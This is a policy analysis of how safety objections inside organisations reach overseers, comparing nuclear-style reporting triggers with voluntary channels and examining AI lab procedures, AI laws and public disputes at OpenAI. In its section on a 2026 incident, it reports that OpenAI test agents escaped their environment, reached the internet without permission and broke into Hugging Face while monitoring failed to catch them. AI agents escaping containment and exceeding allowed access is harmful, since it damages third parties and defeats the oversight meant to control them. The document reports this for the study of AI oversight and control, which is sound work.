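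Congress had reached a similar compromise in 1975, when a House committee wanted a memo by Thomas Boyatt, a diplomat who had criticised US policy on Cyprus. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger refused to release it under Boyatt's name. The committee eventually accepted a document that mixed Boyatt's text with other material, so that readers couldn't tell which parts were his. This protected Boyatt better than redacting his name would have, but made it harder to judge his expertise or the strength of his original warning.

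Access in 2023 gave legislators a reliable text without exposing the authors to the public. But McCaul read the message 22 months after it was sent, far too late to affect the evacuation. Neither the dispute nor the Federal Reserve studies tested whether sharing a message in confidence discourages people from writing later ones.

### Automatic and voluntary routes compared

Voluntary channels cover more kinds of disagreement than triggers do. Any NRC employee can object on their own to almost any technical point. The clearing-house and nuclear triggers cover only a formal committee's advice on subjects within its remit, so they miss objections from a minority of its members. If three of seven members think a reactor modification is unsafe and four support it, the operator has no rejected advice to report. But a voluntary channel carries only the objections people are willing to raise. The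 absence of a notice under a trigger should therefore reassure an overseer more than the absence of voluntary objections, as long as the committee is independent and the organisation obeys the rule.

Triggers also tend to inform overseers sooner. A nuclear operator has to report before it rejects advice, and an accounting officer asks for a direction before the department spends the money. The NRC's non-concurrence process works just as early, but it informs only people inside the agency. Outsiders learned of Peck's objection after a year and could read the Kabul message after almost two years. Where the law says only "promptly", though, an organisation can argue about what the word means, and a regulator may learn of a decision after it has taken effect.

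How hard it is to object depends on who has to act. A nuclear safety committee member who recommends a delay acts as part of a group and is doing a job the licence requires, and management sends the notice. An accounting officer has to confront the minister alone. Ministerial directions are automatic only after that confrontation, and the absence of directions on large projects suggests how much it deters people. Someone who files a differing professional opinion has no formal role to protect them and may be challenging a manager who writes their appraisal.

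Managers can defeat a voluntary channel just by making people reluctant to use it, and may do so unintentionally. To defeat a trigger, they have to change what the committee says or how they describe its advice. They could appoint agreeable members, learn the committee's view informally before asking for advice, or persuade it to call a recommendation an observation. ONR's powers over membership and its right to the minutes make some of this harder, but informal pressure before a meeting is still hard to detect.

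A trigger also makes it easier for investigators to prove a violation. While the safety of a reactor modification may remain a matter of judgment for years, an inspector can establish whether the operator rejected its committee's advice and failed to tell ONR by comparing the minutes with what the operator did.

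## What AI labs record and what the law makes them pass on

A British nuclear operator has to tell its regulator before it rejects its safety committee's advice. AI labs have safety committees too, and OpenAI now plans to have someone write down the case against each major training run. The AI laws of California, New York and the European Union require reports about models and accidents, and they protect some employees who choose to speak up, but they don't require a lab to tell anyone outside that its experts disagreed.

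### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI has two overlapping sets of rules. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, applies parts of that approach to its legal duties in California and the EU.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the process starts with automated tests. Staff set "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group also judges how sound the tests were and can ask for deeper work, such as attacks by human experts, so the scores alone aren't decisive.

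If the model needs safeguards, a second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how someone could cause harm with it, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. It also lists any notable limitations of the information. A tester who thinks the team stopped probing too early could have that doubt listed if the report's writers agreed.

The group then sends its recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI promises to document the reports the group received, along with the group's decision and reasoning. So if leadership releases a model against the group's advice, there should be a written record of what the group recommended and why. But the promise covers only the group's collective view. If five members outvote four, OpenAI could keep the promise without recording the four members' reasons.

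Employees can see more of this record than outsiders can. They may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. An engineer could discover overruled advice by comparing the recommendation with what the company did. The public gets the test results and the company's reasoning for the release, which the company may summarise or redact. The framework's list of public disclosures does not include the group's recommendation.

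The group's advice may also look milder than its members' concerns. It is supposed to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible, but a member who fears a disaster and one who wants a small improvement may back the same modest request, such as an extra filter. An overseer who saw only the request would struggle to tell how worried the members were.

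OpenAI has set itself one rule that resembles a reporting trigger. If another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the other company, and judge that the overall risk has not meaningfully risen. The same mechanism would work for disclosing overruled advice, but the public disclosures in OpenAI's framework include no such commitment.

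The record also depends on who runs the tests. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (August 2026) reported, following the *Financial Times*, that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. A shared boss may protect testers from managers who want a quick release, but may also lead them to share that boss's view, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

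Doubts could also appear in the records OpenAI keeps under its Frontier Governance Framework. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might stop holding, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts. An adviser who thinks a patient attacker could defeat the safeguards might get "an attacker with two weeks to spend" listed as one of those conditions. A regulator could then test whether the safeguards withstand such an attacker without knowing who raised the concern.

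OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. Under that practice, a tester with a well-founded doubt can prevail without needing a majority, and the file may then contain no dissent.

Under the same framework, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee serious risks for EU purposes, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviews material changes to the framework. The company publishes those changes, with its justifications, within 30 days. The framework gives neither group a right to hear about individual objections, so both probably rely on what management chooses to show them.

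### A written case against each training run

OpenAI's newer guidelines, which concern safety cases, come closer to a compulsory record of dissent. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that the company should require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star".

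The financial news site Wallstreetcn described the procedure in a Chinese-language article by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

1. The training team writes a safety case. It covers how the team trains the model to behave as intended, how it confines the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
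3. The training team has to respond to the dissent report.
4. Senior leaders review the safety case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
5. Internal overseers, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the safety case. Auditors get enough access to check whether it holds up.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

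Someone assigned to object should suffer less for it personally, because criticism is part of the job. If the assignment produces a dissent report for every run, an overseer can learn from a report's contents but not from its existence.

Suppose the people who write these reports rate the risk unacceptable for 50% of dangerous runs and 10% of sound ones. If 5% of runs are dangerous, a run with that rating has about a 21% chance of being dangerous. After a few dozen runs, a regulator could also see how often each writer gives that rating, which is much harder to learn from objections that people volunteer. The reports would be less useful if the people writing them worked for the training team's manager or expected that team to review their work the following month.

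The vetoes are harder to interpret. Suppose three leaders judge independently, and each would object to 60% of dangerous runs and 15% of sound ones, like the reviewer in the earlier calculations. If each leader vetoed every run they objected to, together they would stop about 94% of dangerous runs but also 39% of sound ones. A lab is unlikely to tolerate losing that many sound runs, so leaders will presumably veto only in extreme cases.

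If each leader vetoes only 20% of dangerous runs and 1% of sound ones, a run with at least one veto has about a 46% chance of being dangerous. If no leader vetoes a run, the chance falls only from 5% to 2.7%. A leader may have serious doubts without vetoing the run, so an overseer would learn much less from the absence of a veto than from the leaders' written comments.

An objection can still matter after approval. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the guidelines call for an immediate plan to pause all affected runs. The leader in charge of a run is personally accountable for its safety case, and OpenAI includes this in performance reviews. This gives the leader reason to take the dissent report seriously, but also to want it to be mild.

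### Disputes about what to publish

OpenAI also has a procedure for disagreements about disclosure. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and publishing cases of misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developers didn't intend. The company released six reports with it on model behaviour from the previous six months.

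Two months later, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, employees can flag a safety incident for possible public disclosure, and disagreements over disclosure go to the Safety Advisory Group.

This lets an employee press for publication without leaking anything. But the group may have a conflict of interest. If it recommended releasing a model that later misbehaved, it would be deciding whether the public should hear about an incident that reflects badly on its advice.

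Outsiders also need to know how many requests for disclosure a company rejected. Suppose employees asked it to disclose 20 incidents in a year and it published six. The other 14 might have been trivial or the most embarrassing of the 20. A yearly count of rejected requests, with a brief reason for each, would help a regulator decide whether to look further.

The September guidelines are stricter for severe misalignment. OpenAI should publish its findings once an investigation ends, and employees can ask for the original transcripts and samples from the misaligned model, as 卜 reports. An employee who doubts the official explanation could therefore check it against the evidence, which would make any objection easier for an outsider to assess.

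Outsiders may not learn of a successful objection even when the company is fairly open. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. An outsider who knows only about the delay can't tell whether everyone wanted it or a few testers had to fight for it.

The company's three procedures compare as follows.

| | Releasing a model | Starting or continuing a training run | Publishing an incident |
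|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the case | Safety Advisory Group | Training team, with a second person writing the case against | Any employee |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Safety Advisory Group, if there is a dispute |
| What the company writes down | The group's decision and reasoning | Safety case, dissent report and the team's response | A public report, if it discloses the incident |
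| Who outside management can see it | A board committee oversees the process, and the public gets the company's reasoning | The board committee and auditors can see the safety case | The public, if OpenAI publishes |

### Assessors inside the company

An outside evaluator who works on a lab's premises can hear about disagreements that nobody wrote down. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot. They are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The pilot has protocols for secure on-site work, discussions with employees, dispute resolution and publication.

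The discussions with employees are the most promising part for learning about dissent, because an assessor who can talk to a tester doesn't depend on a write-up that may have left out the tester's doubt. Assessors are also better able than a regulator with only a few engineers to judge whether that doubt is justified.

No law requires OpenAI to host these assessors, so it could narrow or end the pilot. The assessors also need employees to feel safe talking to them. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that communications about their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, an assessor who hears no objections has only weak evidence that employees have none.

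The protocols also include periods for responsible disclosure before publication, which normally give a company time to fix a weakness before others can exploit it. Such a delay is reasonable for details of a security flaw, but harder to justify for a disagreement between assessors and management about a risk, because a regulator could learn of the disagreement without learning how to exploit the flaw.

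### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also involve senior bodies in their most serious safety decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares the companies' policies from that year. Anthropic's policy provided for escalating high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board. The company was also to write an "affirmative case" about the danger that a model might pursue its own goals, identifying the most pressing risks and explaining how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

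An affirmative case explains why its writers think a model is safe. It is like the first step of OpenAI's September procedure without the second, in which someone writes the opposing case. The trustees may be more independent than executives, but if they receive only the affirmative case, they have to find its weaknesses themselves. They could ask for the strongest internal objection and the company's answer to it.

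Google DeepMind's policy applied when a model reached an alert threshold, meaning test results that suggested it might soon be dangerous. Corporate bodies would then review and approve the company's response plan. The policy gave three examples: an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council and a Trust and Compliance Council. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.)

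These councils approve plans instead of just advising on them, so the nuclear regulator's worry about committees that endorse proposals applies to them. A refusal could also leave little trace, because staff might revise the plan until the council accepts it. An overseer would learn more from the first version, with the council's objections, than from the approved one.

It would also help to know, before a dispute arises, which council will decide it. The policy described the councils only as examples of appropriate bodies, so the company could choose among them. If one council were much stricter than the others, that choice could determine the outcome.

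AI companies sometimes disagree about safety in public. In August 2026, after OpenAI paused some of its work, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Either company's public position may hide a split among its experts, so a regulator could ask each company's safety staff separately whether they agree with Anthropic's argument.

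### What California requires

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

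A summary does not have to mention disagreement. If three of nine assessors thought the risk was high and six thought it was low, the company could report only that it had assessed the risk as low. The report might describe the company's conclusion accurately and still leave the state far too confident in it.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports arrive only after something has gone wrong. In the earlier example of 2,000 releases, 100 had a serious problem, and a reviewer objected to 60 of those beforehand. If one serious problem in ten led to a reportable incident, the state would hear about ten of the 100 through incident reports. Reporting objections would have flagged 60 early, but it would also have produced 285 false alarms.

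The law's whistleblower rules are more relevant to dissent. They give special protection to "covered employees", whom Kodama and Chen describe as California-based staff responsible for assessing or managing risk. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger or breach. Other California employees are protected when they report violations of law, but the separate test for danger does not cover them.

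A doubt about a small chance of failure may not meet this test, or the similar one in the Senate bill. The possible harm must also be very large. Under OpenAI's framework, which follows the California definition, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The standard for using it is lower, since the employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information indicates such a danger or a violation. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

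The channel could produce a useful record of the employee's concern and the company's answer. It also bypasses managers who might have left the concern out of a write-up. But the law only requires the company to give that record to its own leaders, so the state doesn't automatically hear about it if the directors read it and do nothing.

California law can make dissent procedures compulsory in one indirect way. It penalizes large developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks, so if a lab promised in its framework to record minority views and send them to a regulator, breaking that promise would be a violation.

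OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is its framework under SB 53, but the company introduced the dissent report in separate guidelines. The penalty for breaking a framework therefore probably doesn't cover a missing dissent report. The penalty also gives company lawyers a reason to keep new safety procedures out of the framework, because missing a step outside it would be embarrassing but not unlawful.

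### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models normally apply to those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply. Meta declined, so it must show its compliance another way. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

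The Code addresses internal disagreement more fully than California's law does. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, signatories must allow staff to challenge decisions about risk, maintain channels for raising concerns, keep risk staff independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly.

Measure 8.3 of the Code, on risk culture, mentions two signs an overseer could check. One is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns. The other is that staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts on what they report. The survey results would help a regulator interpret a lack of recorded objections.

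Signatories also send the European AI Office a report on each model, with their reasons for accepting its risks. The Code asks them to describe how they decided to proceed, including whether outside input informed the decision. This comes closest to a duty to disclose disagreement. A company whose advisory group split five to four could report the vote and explain why the majority prevailed, but it could also describe the process by saying only that executives decided after consulting the group.

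The AI Office can also learn from outside evaluators. The Code generally requires labs to have independent external evaluators assess each new frontier model, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. Their conclusions may differ from those of the lab's own testers, but that disagreement may not be the same as the one inside the lab.

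The EU also protects people who report. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, as long as that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblowing directive has given enforceable protection to employees whose contracts fall under EU law. They can contact the AI Office through an online tool.

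Some employees fall outside these protections because of where they work. A Google DeepMind tester who works in London on a British contract has neither California's special protection nor the directive's, and would have to rely on British law and the company's promise under the Code. The tester may know as much about the model as a colleague in California, so their objection could be just as useful to an overseer.

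### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires more detailed safety frameworks than California's SB 53, and incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as otherwise quite similar. Faster reporting will help New York respond to accidents, but it won't help the state learn about disputes over releases, because those aren't accidents.

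The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect testers whom neither California nor EU law covers, but it would not require them to report.

Suppose most of a nine-member advisory group supports a release, but two members, both cyber specialists, judge the safeguards inadequate and ask for a three-week delay. The company follows the majority. Under these rules, an overseer would learn the following.

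| Rule | What the overseer receives | Would it reveal the specialists' objection? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework | A general account of how the company manages risk | No |
| SB 53 regular summaries | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models | Only if the company mentions it, and the summary may not cover a public release |
| SB 53 and RAISE incident reports | An account of an incident after it happens | Not normally |
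| SB 53 whistleblower protection | Whatever the specialists decide to report | Yes, if they come forward and accept the risk |
| EU model report | The company's reasons for accepting the risk and how it decided | Only if the company includes it |
| EU incident reports | An account of a serious incident, with its causes | Possibly, if the investigation traces the cause back to the decision |

Even a rule like the one for British nuclear sites would miss this case, because the company followed its committee's advice. The European AI Office could still learn of the split by using its power to request information, if it asked for the group's votes and reasons. But it would get a useful answer only if the company had written them down.

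## What overseers did when disagreement at AI labs became public

Months before OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026, two employees warned executives by email that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its models properly during tests. In August, members of Congress asked OpenAI whether anyone had warned it. They learned of the emails from a newspaper in late September.

### The emails before the Hugging Face breach

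OpenAI employees were worried that the company wasn't appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company took no extra precautions as a result, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report.

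These emails are close to ideal as recorded dissent. The employees wrote them before anyone knew what would happen and described a particular weakness, and the executives' reply is also known. But the public knows the emails only from press reports, which don't give their exact dates. If "months before" means at least two months, the emails were more than four months old when the *Times* described them on 29 September.

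The incident that followed began as a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's agents escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

Overseers reacted to the breach within weeks. MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026) reports that on 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), they expressed concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time. They did not yet know about the emails, which concerned the same subject.

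On 10 August, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI a letter with 23 questions and asked for answers by 24 August. In the sixth question, they asked whether "internal or external actors" had warned the company that it was at risk of such an incident, and if so, what it had done about the warning (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

OpenAI replied on 31 August, largely by pointing to its public presentations and to reports by outside investigators. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed nine matters it had left open, such as how often models had reached the internet without permission. Casar didn't present the list as complete, and it did not include the question about warnings. Someone who doesn't know that a warning exists can easily fail to notice that a long reply doesn't mention it.

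After the *Times* report, 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI again on 29 October and pointed out that its August reply had not mentioned the employees' warnings, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The letter came 80 days after Casar's group first questioned the company.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it left out

OpenAI had been fairly open about other warning signs. In a technical report on 26 August, it disclosed that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on duty had decided not to stop the test. An internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month before that. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI accepted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

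The company told the public about the June alert within two months, but the public learned of the employees' emails only from a newspaper. An alert helps an overseer work out what the models did and how the staff on duty responded. The emails and the reply help an overseer judge what senior managers did when told about a weakness, and managers have more reason to leave that out of the company's disclosures.

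Outside investigators were unlikely to find the emails either. According to Casar, the investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The employees had written to the executives well before 26 June.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He accepted that it needed to improve its practices faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development, according to 凤凰网.

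The executives answered the warning, so they can't have ignored it completely, but it is still unclear whether they considered the risk and judged it acceptable or looked only at the release date. Their reported reply suggests they looked only at the date, but a short email could leave out an assessment they had made elsewhere. An overseer would need to see whatever else they wrote at the time to know whether they had made one.

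The reason for the August omission is also uncertain. Whoever drafted the reply may not have known about the emails. OpenAI could also argue that a complaint about monitoring isn't a warning about "such an incident". That reading would be strained, since several of the lawmakers' other questions were about monitoring, but it shows how a company can avoid disclosing an objection without lying.

Some evidence suggests that the two employees were right about the weakness. Constantin reports that OpenAI said in late October that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. Better monitoring might therefore have given the company time to stop the agents. A live test would be stronger evidence, because people who build a monitor after an incident already know what it needs to catch.

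Employees told the *Times* that colleagues had for months raised concerns about testing and that the company had ignored them or acted too slowly. An overseer weighing the two emails would also want to know how often staff had complained before releases that went well, and whether they had reached their views independently.

Casar's group could not force OpenAI to answer. Its members were in the House minority, and only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange for AI chief executives to testify under oath, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. When McCaul obtained the Kabul message, by contrast, he chaired a committee that could issue subpoenas and threaten contempt.

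State officials had more power. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve internal documents. Neither step depended on the emails, which weren't yet public. But the request to preserve documents could matter a great deal for records of dissent, because investigators can't recover an objection that a company has deleted. Since 29 September, investigators have also known which emails to ask for.

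### Security complaints that took years to surface

Other warnings at OpenAI took much longer to become public. Some employees raised concerns about its internal security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the matter. They told senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain the company's secrets fairly easily. One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their work.

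Reuters published this on 4 November 2026, nearly four years after the earliest complaints. By then, US prosecutors had charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and is one of the world's most targeted organisations. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the shared repository doesn't contain its model weights. The dispute is therefore partly about how much damage an intruder could have done.

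In August 2026, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. The move came within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, so management may have acted because of the breach, after years of complaints had failed to persuade it.

After a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, sent the board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI told staff about the breach in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or law enforcement. It dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024, and the *Times* reported the breach that July (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI said the memo did not lead to his dismissal.

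The same summer, senators asked OpenAI whether employees had raised concerns about its cybersecurity, in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Schatz. Casar's group asked nearly the same question in 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, asked the company how it had changed its employee agreements to let staff take concerns to federal regulators without penalty. Grassley wrote after employees had warned that OpenAI rushed the safety tests of its latest model (Press Herald, 2024).

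Grassley's request concerned the terms on which employees could speak, which would help future objectors. It was less suited to finding out whether the company had rushed that test. An overseer trying to find that out would have needed to ask for the test plan, the original schedule and any written objections to changing it.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the outside investigators. Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases. Days earlier, OpenAI had published its plan to have someone write the case against each major training run.

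The public dispute is about why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, so it differs from an objection to a release. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give the specific reasons in public.

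The three researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October. Each had a different explanation:

- Korbak was told, in a meeting, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its rules for such an investigation while he was working on it.
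- Wang was accused of reading an executive's email. She said that the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she had reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.
- Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of trouble. He said that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and that his managers and some directors knew about the work.

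All three denied being the source of a press story about the design of OpenAI's newest models. Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour about a board-level memo and say the company never raised it with them.

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to control what staff share. A technical detail that helps a safety group may also help a competitor or a foreign government, and employees can't each decide which rules to follow. Some OpenAI staff had complained for years that its controls were too loose. A company that responds to such complaints will probably restrict the informal contacts that safety researchers rely on, even if it isn't trying to silence them.

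The researchers also have a reasonable case, because an outside investigation needs someone inside to answer questions, and that person will often have to judge what to share before there are written rules. If OpenAI had clear evidence of serious misconduct, it could have described the type of information involved without revealing the information itself. It may have stayed silent on legal advice or to protect the employees' privacy, but outsiders therefore can't check its account.

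Part of the evidence may no longer exist. OpenAI reportedly examined the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. The setting doesn't show that the researchers shared anything confidential, since many people use it for ordinary privacy. Without the messages, both OpenAI and the researchers would struggle to prove whether they had broken the company's rules.

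In their letter of 29 October, the 20 House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The answers would help show which of the two accounts is right. OpenAI's explanation would be harder to believe if other employees had shared similar information and kept their jobs, and more plausible if it had dismissed people for similar breaches unrelated to safety.

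The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November. There seems to be no public reply from OpenAI.

The legislators also wanted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models on hold until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its pause in training and evaluating those models had ended on 1 October, four weeks before the letter, so legislators who depend on public statements can be working from information that is a month old.

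The researchers feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR. So far it has not, and in November it named METR as one of its embedded assessors. Altman had promised such access before the dismissals, so the letter may not have influenced the decision. The researchers also feared that colleagues would stop speaking up, which is much harder for an outsider to check.

### Resignations and an open letter

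Dissent has also become public when people resigned or signed a petition. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew responses in Congress and New York City, and David Robinson published an essay about resigning. A legislator can question someone who has resigned, but not the anonymous author of a leaked email. However, a former employee's knowledge of the lab ends the day they leave, and a confidentiality agreement may still cover the details an overseer most needs.

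The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the breach. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories, about a third, worked at OpenAI.

The number of signatures is informative because hundreds of people at one company signed publicly and together. The number also made signing safer, since a company can't easily fire 394 people. But the letter doesn't identify a particular decision for an overseer to examine. A signatory may think their own employer is careless, or may think it is careful and want rules to restrain its competitors.

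Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later took a similar position, calling for a slowdown in September with support from Altman and others. In November, he proposed a law requiring outside testing and risk assessments in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The petition may have helped make such proposals respectable, but its separate effect is hard to estimate because the breach and other incidents happened over the same summer. The petition was also unusual as dissent because the signatories and their chief executives partly agreed.

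### The OpenAI board in 2023

An earlier dispute at OpenAI showed how little a public disagreement can reveal. On 17 November 2023, the board removed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and giving no example. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

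Because the statement was so brief, outsiders supplied their own explanations. Many assumed the directors had discovered something dangerous about the company's technology, while others pointed to personal conflict. Fortune (2024) reports that Altman had earlier criticised a director, Helen Toner, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing, and in March 2024 the company published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The firm concluded that the previous directors had fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal. Meanwhile, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the SEC was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors.

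Much more detailed evidence existed at the time. In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to remove Altman, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the independent directors. The public learned of the testimony almost two years after the dispute. If the directors had published a careful summary of their evidence in 2023, employees and regulators could have judged it before Altman returned.

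The directors may have had legal reasons to say little, and the memo contained one side's accusations. But the WilmerHale summary doesn't settle the matter for an overseer, because a board that included Altman's supporters commissioned the inquiry. A breakdown of trust can also affect safety if directors believe they aren't getting accurate information.

### Specific objections and general warnings

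The cases where the dispute and its route to the public are known compare as follows.

| Case | What was in dispute | Form of the record | Delay before outsiders learned of it | Route | What overseers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's removal, 2023 | Whether directors could trust the chief executive | Brief public statement and a private memo | None for the statement, almost two years for the memo | Announcement, then a lawsuit | The SEC reportedly examined statements to investors |
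| Security complaints at OpenAI | Whether secrets were too easy to steal | A memo to the board and other complaints to leaders | About a year for the memo, nearly four years for the earliest complaints | Press | Senators asked in 2024 whether staff had raised concerns |
| Emails on monitoring | Whether OpenAI was watching its models properly in tests | Emails and the executives' reply | Probably more than four months | Press | House Democrats challenged OpenAI's omission |
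| *Pacing the Frontier* | How fast companies should automate AI development | Open letter | None | Published by the signatories | Hard to separate from their response to the breach |
| Dismissal of three researchers | Whether they broke rules on sensitive information | Letter written afterwards | About a week | Press, then the researchers | House Democrats asked for the reasons |

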